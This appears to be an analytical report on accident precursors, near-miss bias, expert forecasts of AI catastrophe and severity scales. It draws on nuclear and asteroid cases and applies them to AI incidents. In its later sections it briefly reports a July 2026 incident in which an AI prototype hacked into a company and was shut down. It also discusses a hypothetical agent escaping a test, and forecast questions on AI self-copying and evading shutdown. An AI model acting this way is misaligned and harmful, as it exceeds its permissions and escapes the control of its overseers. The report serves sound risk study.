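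The highest scores come from the 1970s. In 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama. One reactor lost all of its emergency cooling systems, and the event scored 0.4. In 1978 faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California showed enough water in a steam generator that was drying out, and that event scored 0.3. Those two events alone add up to 0.7 expected accidents, and American power reactors had one core-damage accident that decade, at Three Mile Island. The scores are not grossly inconsistent with that record, but one accident is a very weak test of the method.

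### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In February 2002, during repairs to cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel, one nozzle came loose. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel around the nozzle, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold back the reactor's water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

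Later that year the company found two more problems at Davis-Besse. After a large leak, the plant would have to collect the spilled water in a sump and pump it back over the fuel. Flaking paint and other debris could have clogged the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treats all three faults as present together for one year. Most of the risk comes from a single sequence in which the lid bursts and causes a large leak. The analysts put the rate of such a burst at 3 in a million per hour, which over 8,760 hours is about 2.6%. They gave the sump a 20% chance of clogging and the operators an 80% chance of failing to recover from that:

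0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0042.

There was also a 1% chance that the operators would fail to start recirculating the water at all, which adds 0.026 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. The sum is about 0.0044, the same as the published figure for this sequence.

A medium-sized leak had a probability of about 1.5%. The high-pressure pumps would then certainly fail, and the operators had a 6% chance of not cooling the reactor quickly enough to use other pumps, so this sequence adds 0.0009. Smaller contributions bring the total to 0.0062. Subtracting the plant's ordinary risk of 0.00006 leaves 0.0061, or about 1 in 160. This supports the published total, but one column in the document contains an error. It gives an increase of 0.0047 for the large leak, which is more than that sequence's entire probability.

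The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Experts had to estimate how fast the cavity might have grown, and the 20% for the sump is just the geometric mean of 10% and 40%. Even after almost three years of work, including laboratory tests of the pumps, plausible changes to the assumptions gave results from about 0.002 to 0.03.

The history of the sump figure is more worrying. The NRC's models for all plants of this type had put the chance of sump failure at 1 in 20,000, and an influential 1975 study had put it at 1 in a million, with almost no explanation. By the time of the Davis-Besse analysis, the estimated chance of sump failure after a large leak from the lid was between 1% and 10%, even without the extra debris. The models had treated a fairly likely failure as close to impossible for decades, so any precursor score that depended on the sump was too low.

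The three faults were also far more dangerous together than apart. When the analysts assumed that everything else was normal, the corroded lid scored about 6 in 10,000, the sump about 1 in a million and the pumps about 3 in a million. The combined score was ten times their sum, because a clogged sump matters only after a leak, and the corroded lid had made a leak much more likely. The NRC's enforcement process grades each of a company's failings separately, so it would have left out most of the combined risk.

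The risk estimate depended as much on which hazards were known as on the model used. In late 2001 the NRC let Davis-Besse run about six weeks past a deadline for inspecting its nozzles. The analysts later calculated the risk of those six weeks from cracked nozzles alone, since that was the danger under discussion, and got 6 in a million, a thousand times lower than the final score. The shorter period accounts for a factor of about nine, and the rest comes from leaving out the cavity, the debris and the pumps.

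There had been signs of the cavity. Boric acid and corrosion deposits had built up on the plant's air coolers. NEI Magazine reports that workers had to clean the coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when they hadn't needed cleaning. The company thought the deposits were reddish-brown because of corrosion on the coolers themselves. It later said that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

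### The warning before Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse had also produced a much more famous warning 25 years earlier. On September 24, 1977, a false signal cut off the water supply to one of its steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open, which let cooling water escape as steam.

The operators didn't realize they had a leak. The gauge they relied on showed the water level rising, because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank where the gauge was. They had learned in training never to overfill that tank, so they shut off the emergency pumps. About twenty minutes later they worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, wrote years later that the event began almost exactly like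 the one at Three Mile Island (Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*).

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, saw the danger. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues that operators needed precise instructions on when they could safely turn off the emergency pumps. He thought the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the fuel. Another department raised a technical question about his proposal that nobody settled, and the company sent its customers no new instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks".

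Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had other chances to address the problem. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, raised a similar concern with Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978 and waited nine months for a reply. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pressed the issue inside the agency for months, finally got a meeting with two of its commissioners on March 22, 1979.

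Six days later the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. This time the reactor had been close to full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The control room had an indicator light, added after a valve stuck at the same plant earlier, but it showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve. The Commission concluded that heeding Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident.

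This accident led the NRC to start scoring precursors. An outside review group had recommended this in 1978, and the agency set up the program in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The 1977 stuck valve at Davis-Besse foreshadowed the worst accident in American nuclear power, but its score on the NRC list is 1 in 1,000. That December, a test at the same plant found that neither of its emergency feedwater pumps was reliable. The failed test is little remembered, but its score is 3 in 100, thirty times higher than the stuck valve's.

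A low score for the stuck valve may be right for Davis-Besse, which was at low power and whose operators caught the problem, but it is a poor guide to the risk at the other plants. If each of the ten stuck valves, including the one at Three Mile Island, had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the probability of at least one such accident would have been about 1%. The owners may have been very unlucky, but it is more likely that a stuck valve at full power was much more dangerous than that. Operators at every plant of this design had similar training and would tend to make the same mistake, which was the subject of Dunn's memo. A precursor score measures how close one plant came to an accident, so an event with a low score can still expose a weakness that many plants share.

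### What accident records show about the largest losses

Statisticians can also count actual accidents instead of using plant models. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collects 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014, each of which killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. It converts all the harm to dollars, counting each death as $6 million.

Some of the trends are encouraging. The number of accidents per reactor costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s, then leveled off after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactors each year. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

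The tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, so an observer who followed only the median would have wrongly thought that the danger was shrinking. The later accidents fit a Pareto law with an exponent of about 0.55. At that exponent, about 28% of accidents above $20 million should cost more than $200 million, 8% more than $2 billion and 2% more than $20 billion. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

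The largest accidents may not follow the same pattern as the rest. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds them too large even for a Pareto law and calls them "dragon kings", meaning extreme events with their own mechanism. The suggested mechanism here is that a radiation release above some threshold turns into a runaway disaster. Ayoub and Sornette (2022) find a similar pattern in the severity of precursors. If this is right, even careful extrapolation from ordinary accidents would underestimate the worst ones.

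All of this rests on little data. Only 59 of the accidents above $20 million happened after 1980, and one of them dominates the total. Wheatley and colleagues first estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They revised this to a 50% chance every 60 to 150 years in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), which used 216 events.

Nuclear engineers also object that each accident leads to new designs and procedures, so the old accidents happened at plants unlike today's. The 2015 paper replies that drivers and companies learn from their accidents too, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the claims. That reply is reasonable for a fleet of reactors that changes slowly. The paper also argues that plant models underestimate risk, and the sump at Davis-Besse illustrates how that can happen.

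### Heinrich's ratio

Many safety managers have believed that minor accidents predict major ones at a fixed rate. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an insurance company, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) gave a ratio of 300 accidents without injury and 29 with minor injuries for every one that caused a major injury. The ratio, usually drawn as a triangle, suggests that a company can prevent deaths by reducing the number of small accidents of any kind.

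The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is weak. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who reviewed Heinrich's work decades later, found no surviving records to check it against. Heinrich also meant the ratio to apply only to accidents of the same kind, but many of his followers dropped that condition.

The total number of incidents can fall much faster than the expected number of deaths. A refinery might have 1,000 slips and 4 gas leaks a year. If one slip in 10,000 kills someone and one gas leak in 20 does, the site should expect 0.1 deaths a year from slips and 0.2 from gas leaks. Halving the slips would almost halve the total number of incidents but reduce expected deaths only from 0.3 to 0.25 a year.

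In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Managers had been tracking the rate of personal injuries, which was low. The US Chemical Safety Board found at least eight earlier incidents in which the same part of the plant had released flammable vapor. A count of injuries such as cut fingers couldn't reveal much about the risk of an explosion, but the vapor releases could have, because they had the same cause as the explosion.

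Small events are good predictors of large ones when the same mechanism produces both, which is why the stuck valve of 1977 was such a useful warning. Any total that mixes many kinds of AI failure is therefore suspect. A thousand invented legal citations, for example, are very little evidence of whether an agent will break out of a test.

### Near misses that look like successes

Even a near miss with the right mechanism is useful only if people recognize it. NASA's engineers had seen foam break off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hit the shuttle on earlier flights, all of which landed safely. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy report, says the earlier foam strikes were obvious predictors in hindsight, while the early signs at Davis-Besse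 were less clearly related to what followed.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. Participants, including students, NASA staff and contractors, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

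Another of their experiments put people in charge of a Mars rover. A severe dust storm was 95% likely, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Participants could drive on or wait. About 75% of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without that information. Both groups gave the same probability of failure, so knowing about the earlier escapes seems to have made the same risk feel more acceptable.

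Taking comfort from past escapes is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the chance that a storm wrecks the rover is either 40% or 10%, and both seem equally likely. After three safe storms, the estimated risk in the next one should fall from 25% to about 17%. In the experiment, though, participants already knew that the figure was 40%, so past escapes gave them no reason to lower it. With a real near miss, an analyst has to ask what stopped the harm. A safeguard that worked as designed deserves some credit, but the liner at Davis-Besse was designed to prevent corrosion, not to hold back the reactor's water alone.

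How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguish *resilient* near misses, which look like disasters that did not occur, from *vulnerable* ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. Their experiments, on people with varying real experience, were about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. After a resilient near miss, people saw less danger and took more risk than people given no near miss. Details showing how close the harm had come, such as damage to a neighbor's property, canceled this effect and led more people to take precautions.

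These were mostly hypothetical decisions, but airlines behave similarly. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that a carrier's safety improved after accidents, both its own and other airlines', and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after near misses without such signs.

The underlying habit is *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result even when the result was a matter of luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five studies of undergraduates, published in 1988 as *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with heart trouble, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, although they had all the information the surgeon had. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect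 such ratings.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants and found a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A preregistered replication in 2023, with 692 participants, found a much larger one, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This implies that managers at an AI company who see that an escaped agent harmed nobody will probably think better of the people who set up the test than they should, and will be less inclined to change anything.

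### Signal value and overreaction

People sometimes read too much into a small accident. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic noted that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little public disturbance, because people understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic called an accident's power to act as such a warning its *signal value*. In surveys, it was highest for hazards that people dreaded and thought nobody understood well.

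His main example was Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody and was expected to cause few if any cancers, but it ruined the finances of the plant's owner, brought in stricter regulation and strengthened opposition to nuclear power in many countries. Slovic, Roger Kasperson and colleagues then proposed a general account in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). News media, officials and activists pass on information about an event and change its emphasis, and people respond by avoiding products, suing companies or demanding new laws. These responses can do more harm than the event itself. The same process can make a risk seem smaller than it is, as with radon gas in homes, which kills many people but rarely makes the news.

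In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radiation source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. More than 100,000 people lined up for screening, hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away guests from the city, and buyers avoided the region's products. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

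Some of this is rational. A small accident in a poorly understood system can be more informative than a large one in a familiar system, for the same reason that a likelihood ratio can be large when the damage is small. The 1977 stuck valve should have been treated as an important warning, but it had almost no signal value for the public, who never heard of it. The alarm after Three Mile Island led to better training and the precursor program, though it also added costs that did little for safety.

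Public reaction also complicates the accident statistics. Wheatley and colleagues include evacuations, fines and court claims in the cost of an accident, so the heavy tail they found partly reflects how people and governments responded. Measuring the severity of AI incidents in money raises the same difficulty, because a frightening headline can cause a large fall in a company's share price.

### What carries over to AI

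Analysts can apply the central step of precursor analysis to AI by taking the failures that occurred as given and asking what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and finds a working password. For this to end in serious harm, the password would have to open an important system, nobody would have to notice in time, and the backups would have to fail. One analyst gives these steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 1 in 500. Another gives each step 0.5, which makes 1 in 8. These estimates differ by a factor of about 60, compared with about 15 for the main range of assumptions at Davis-Besse.

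The larger disagreement is to be expected, because nobody has failure rates for the safeguards around AI agents. More seriously, there is no agreed model of how an AI accident unfolds. Engineers have spent half a century working out the paths to the one main accident a reactor must avoid, and they still missed the importance of the sump. An AI system might do serious harm through a cyberattack, a biological weapon, a failure in a hospital or some route nobody has listed, and a score based on one of these would leave out the others.

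The NRC's program also leaves out security incidents, and its contractor doesn't review reports of them. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail, but fixed probabilities describe an AI agent poorly because, like an intruder, it can search for a way past each safeguard.

The list of steps is useful even without trustworthy numbers. Both analysts in the example can agree to find out what the password opened, and the answer might remove most of their disagreement. They can also check for other faults present at the same time, since scoring faults separately hid most of the danger at Davis-Besse. Whoever writes up the incident should state how close it came to causing harm and whether a safeguard or luck prevented that harm, because people tend to ignore near misses that look like successes.

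Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the warning. Babcock & Wilcox had a correct analysis of the stuck valve thirteen months before Three Mile Island, and OpenAI's staff had seen related incidents before July 2026, so neither case was mainly a failure to notice.

AI systems change faster than reactors, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. The NRC published its first major set of scores, for events from 1969 to 1979, in June 1982. Those scores were still useful because many of the same reactors were running, with the same valves. A company may replace an AI model within months, so a score for the old model can be out of date before analysts finish calculating it. The test network, permissions and monitoring often stay in use for longer. Incident records that describe these in detail would let analysts rescore old events once they have a better model of AI accidents,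 and check whether the next system is running behind the same weak safeguards.

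## Expert forecasts and surveys of AI risk

Analysts who can't calculate a risk often ask experts to estimate it, but for AI the estimates vary enormously. In late 2025, a large panel of AI experts estimated about a one in five chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030. In 2023, a small group, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, estimated about a one in a thousand chance that AI will destroy or permanently cripple humanity by 2100. The two groups answered different questions, but the disagreement is still very large when everyone answers the same one.

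### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The *Delphi method* collects opinions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, participants see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. This lets people learn from one another's reasons without deferring to whoever is most senior.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. They recruited participants by emailing people in their own database, asking for nominations, posting a public sign-up form and approaching professional networks. Anyone with two years of relevant work or three substantial publications qualified. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, 163 took part.

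For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

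Without new precautions, the average probability of catastrophe was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or spreading itself (21.5%), and for cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). Concentration of power came next at 18.0%, followed by competition between developers at 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With pragmatic precautions, the top two fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

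If those eighteen risks were independent, the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and because they did not ask about the combined probability. Still, anyone who accepts the averages must put the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% or more.

The experts agreed much more about who is responsible than about how bad things could get. The researchers counted answers as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By that test, the panel agreed on most risks that developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility. The researchers didn't apply the test to severity, but they say the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. The average estimate of 21.5% doesn't show this disagreement, because it would be about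 the same whether every expert said 21.5% or 20 in 100 said 80% and the rest said about 7%. When asked for their top three concerns, only 27% of the panel picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

The panel probably leans toward worry. Some members volunteered, and all rated their own specialties, which people often choose because they think the subject is dangerous. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

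### Superforecasters and AI specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts in various fields and 80 *superforecasters*, people with proven records of predicting events over short periods. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

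By the end, the median AI expert estimated a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster estimated 2.13% and 0.38%. Catastrophe here meant about 800 million deaths, so these figures can't be compared directly with the Delphi panel's. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study from the same institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that months of argument had persuaded hardly anyone.

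By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given these four results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

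This is some evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. But the results aren't independent, since all four reflect the same surprise about how fast language models would improve. The right figure is probably much closer to 3, the approximate average ratio for a single result.

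The experts may also have expected faster change in general. Both they and the superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

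The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was related to their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament results so far give little reason to prefer either side's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Which events would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, most of them recommended by people already worried about AI. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours reading, arguing online and taking part in moderated calls, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

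Skeptics and a concerned group estimated the probability that AI would by 2100 cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

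Skeptics thought that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that many things would all have to go right for it to survive. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 40% chance, the chance of extinction is about 1%. If survival takes five steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of extinction is about 67%. The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. They gave 30% and 40% chances of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years.

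Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and what chance of existential catastrophe they would give if it happened. The table shows the group medians for seven of the events. The starting median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
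|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
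| A developer disables a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would also change the estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how they measured this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that testers will find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if they did, she would go up to 28%. Weighted by their chances, her two possible estimates must average 20%, so she would go down to 15.7% if they didn't. The size of a change from an old probability *q* to a new one *p* is

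p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

With base-10 logarithms, this is 0.0080 for the increase and 0.0027 for the decrease. Weighting them by 0.35 and 0.65 gives about 0.0045. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the test result is worth about 2% as much to Alice.

Real participants' answers were on a similar scale. For the concerned group, the most informative event was the safety researchers changing their minds, at 2.4% of the crystal ball's value, followed by a war between major powers at 2.0%. For the skeptics, it was superforecasters changing their minds, at 1.2%, and the safety researchers' change of mind had no value for the median skeptic. Each group would therefore learn most from the people it already trusted, presumably because those people would have seen good evidence.

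The event most likely to bring the groups together was a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. It would have to conclude that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in realistic conditions. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 would converge more on this question than on any other. For the middle pair, knowing the answer should reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. (The forecasts printed for this pair actually give about 21.7.)

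Even that small convergence comes mostly from the case where testers don't find these abilities by 2030 and the concerned group becomes a little less worried. If testers did find them, the skeptics' estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptics thought this very unlikely. They could hardly have said otherwise, since someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%.

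### Events of 2026 on the list

The question about a developer disabling its own AI most closely matches the July 2026 intrusion. It applies to systems that cost at least $10 million to develop and lists hacking without human direction as one of seven kinds of power-seeking. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the break-in. On an ordinary reading, the event in the question has probably happened, though a strict judge might say that storing a prototype isn't disabling it.

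By their own advance statements, neither group should change its view much. The skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the concerned group's from 25% to 30%, a ratio of about 1.3. Both ratios are smaller than the 3 in the invented example of an escaped agent. They are rough, because the medians in the table can come from different people and participants spent only about ten minutes on the question.

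The intrusion doesn't settle the METR question, which would have had a much larger effect on the skeptics. Breaking into a company may count as acquiring resources, but it doesn't show that a model can copy itself or resist being switched off. The "two disasters" question is even further from being settled, since it requires at least $1 billion in damage or 10,000 deaths from the first disaster alone.

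The mathematics question is almost certainly settled. Its list includes the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems, and the Riemann hypothesis, which is both, was proved using AI in November 2026. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, so they underestimated AI again. But they had also said that it would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and the concerned group expected to be slightly less worried. Anyone who now calls the proof a sign of approaching catastrophe should explain what they know that these forecasters didn't.

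### Calibration and rare disasters

Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Experts can agree and still be poorly calibrated, since they may share a mistake. The Delphi figures can be checked against events through late 2030. If none of the 24 risks has caused a catastrophe by then, that will be evidence against the panel's estimates, though its strength depends on how much the risks overlap.

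Forecasts for 2100 are much harder to check, because a quiet decade, like a short run of mild incidents, is weak evidence. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%, ten quiet years favor the second by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Good scores on ordinary questions don't help much in judging these forecasts either, because many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A forecaster who habitually expects little change will score well on those until a disaster happens.

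Naming events in advance makes it harder to reinterpret them afterwards, but it helps less when the question is vaguely worded. A reader of a draft of Rosenberg and colleagues' report pointed out that people who expect AI to be safe will imagine a harmless technicality when they read "an AI resists shutdown", while others will imagine something frightening.

People also predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants who spent ten minutes on the "two disasters" question gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe if the scenario happened. Their median fell to 17% when they spent an hour on a slightly clarified version, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

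The 2023 project also recorded opinions before and after a two-month period, just after GPT-4 came out, when politicians and the public began to take AI risk more seriously. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six gave the policy response as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet concerned participants had often said that particular new policies would hardly change their minds.

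A similar comparison is possible for the July 2026 intrusion. The Delphi panel finished about eight months earlier, and Saeri and colleagues recommend repeating such surveys to track how opinions change. If they put the same questions to the same experts, they could measure how far opinion has shifted. To separate the intrusion's effect from that of other events in 2026, they would also have to ask the experts what caused each change.

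## Severity scales and reporting thresholds

Regulators need rules, written in advance, for rating AI incidents or deciding which ones must be reported, because they can't convene a panel of experts for every incident. Nuclear engineers and astronomers have used such rules for decades, and the best-known scale in each field can rate a danger that has hurt nobody. Most rules drafted for AI, however, start from harm that has already happened.

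### The nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 so that officials could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials separately rate the harm to people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the loss of layered safeguards (*defence in depth*). The highest of these ratings becomes the event's level.

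An event can therefore rate fairly high even if no radiation escapes. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellós plant in Spain disabled several safety systems but released nothing, and it is rated level 3. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse has the same rating. But an event can't rate above level 3 for lost safeguards alone. A fire like the one at Browns Ferry would also get a 3, although its NRC precursor score was about 65 times higher than Davis-Besse's. The cap keeps every near miss below every real accident, which is probably what newspaper readers expect, but it also gives near misses of very different severity the same rating.

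Early ratings can also be far too low. After the tsunami of March 11, 2011, Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on March 12, level 5 on March 18 and level 7 on April 12. France's regulator had rated it level 6 by March 15. Most of the radiation escaped in March, so the change to level 7 mainly reflected better estimates of what had already happened. Japanese officials had also been rating the reactors separately, and in April they combined three of them into one event.

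The only other accident at level 7 is Chernobyl. The geophysicist David Smythe objected in *An Objective Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale* (2011) that the top level hides large differences, since any worse accident would also be a 7. He also complained that the scale mixes magnitude (the size of an event at its source) with intensity (its effects in a particular place), which earthquake scientists keep apart. He proposed a magnitude with no upper limit:

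M = log₁₀(20 × R).

R is the radioactivity that escapes into the air beyond the plant, in terabecquerels, with every substance converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. A standard estimate for Chernobyl is 5.2 million terabecquerels, which gives a magnitude of 8.0. The higher of two official Japanese estimates for Fukushima in April 2011 was 630,000 terabecquerels, which gives 7.1. The scale fits financial costs even worse. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 to be consistent with the cost of smaller accidents.

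Smythe's formula solves the problem at the top of the scale, but it assigns no magnitude to an event that releases nothing, so Vandellós would disappear from the record.

### The asteroid scale

The planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised the Torino scale for asteroids, which astronomers adopted at a conference in Turin in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability that an object will hit Earth with the energy it would release. An object with at least a 1% chance of impact gets a 3 if it could cause local destruction and a 4 if it could devastate a region. If a collision is certain, the object gets an 8 for local destruction, a 9 for regional devastation, and a 10 for a global climatic catastrophe that could threaten civilization.

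Asteroid hazard ratings often rise before they fall because of geometry. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a strip a million kilometers long. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Usually the next observations shorten the strip enough to exclude Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

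In December 2004 astronomers rated Apophis, an asteroid about 350 meters wide, at level 2 on the Torino scale. A day later they raised it to 4, still the highest rating any object has received. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in April 2029 reached 2.7% on December 27. That day astronomers found it in images from March 2004, which ruled out the 2029 impact. A small chance of a hit in 2036 kept it at level 1 until 2006. The much smaller asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in January 2025, and NASA's estimate of its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 peaked at 3.1% on February 18. Its rating fell to 0 within a week.

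Neither rating was a mistake. If astronomers' estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 objects that reach a 3% chance of impact will turn out to be harmless. The early ratings led mostly to more telescope time, which takes few resources and is the response most likely to show whether an object will hit Earth.

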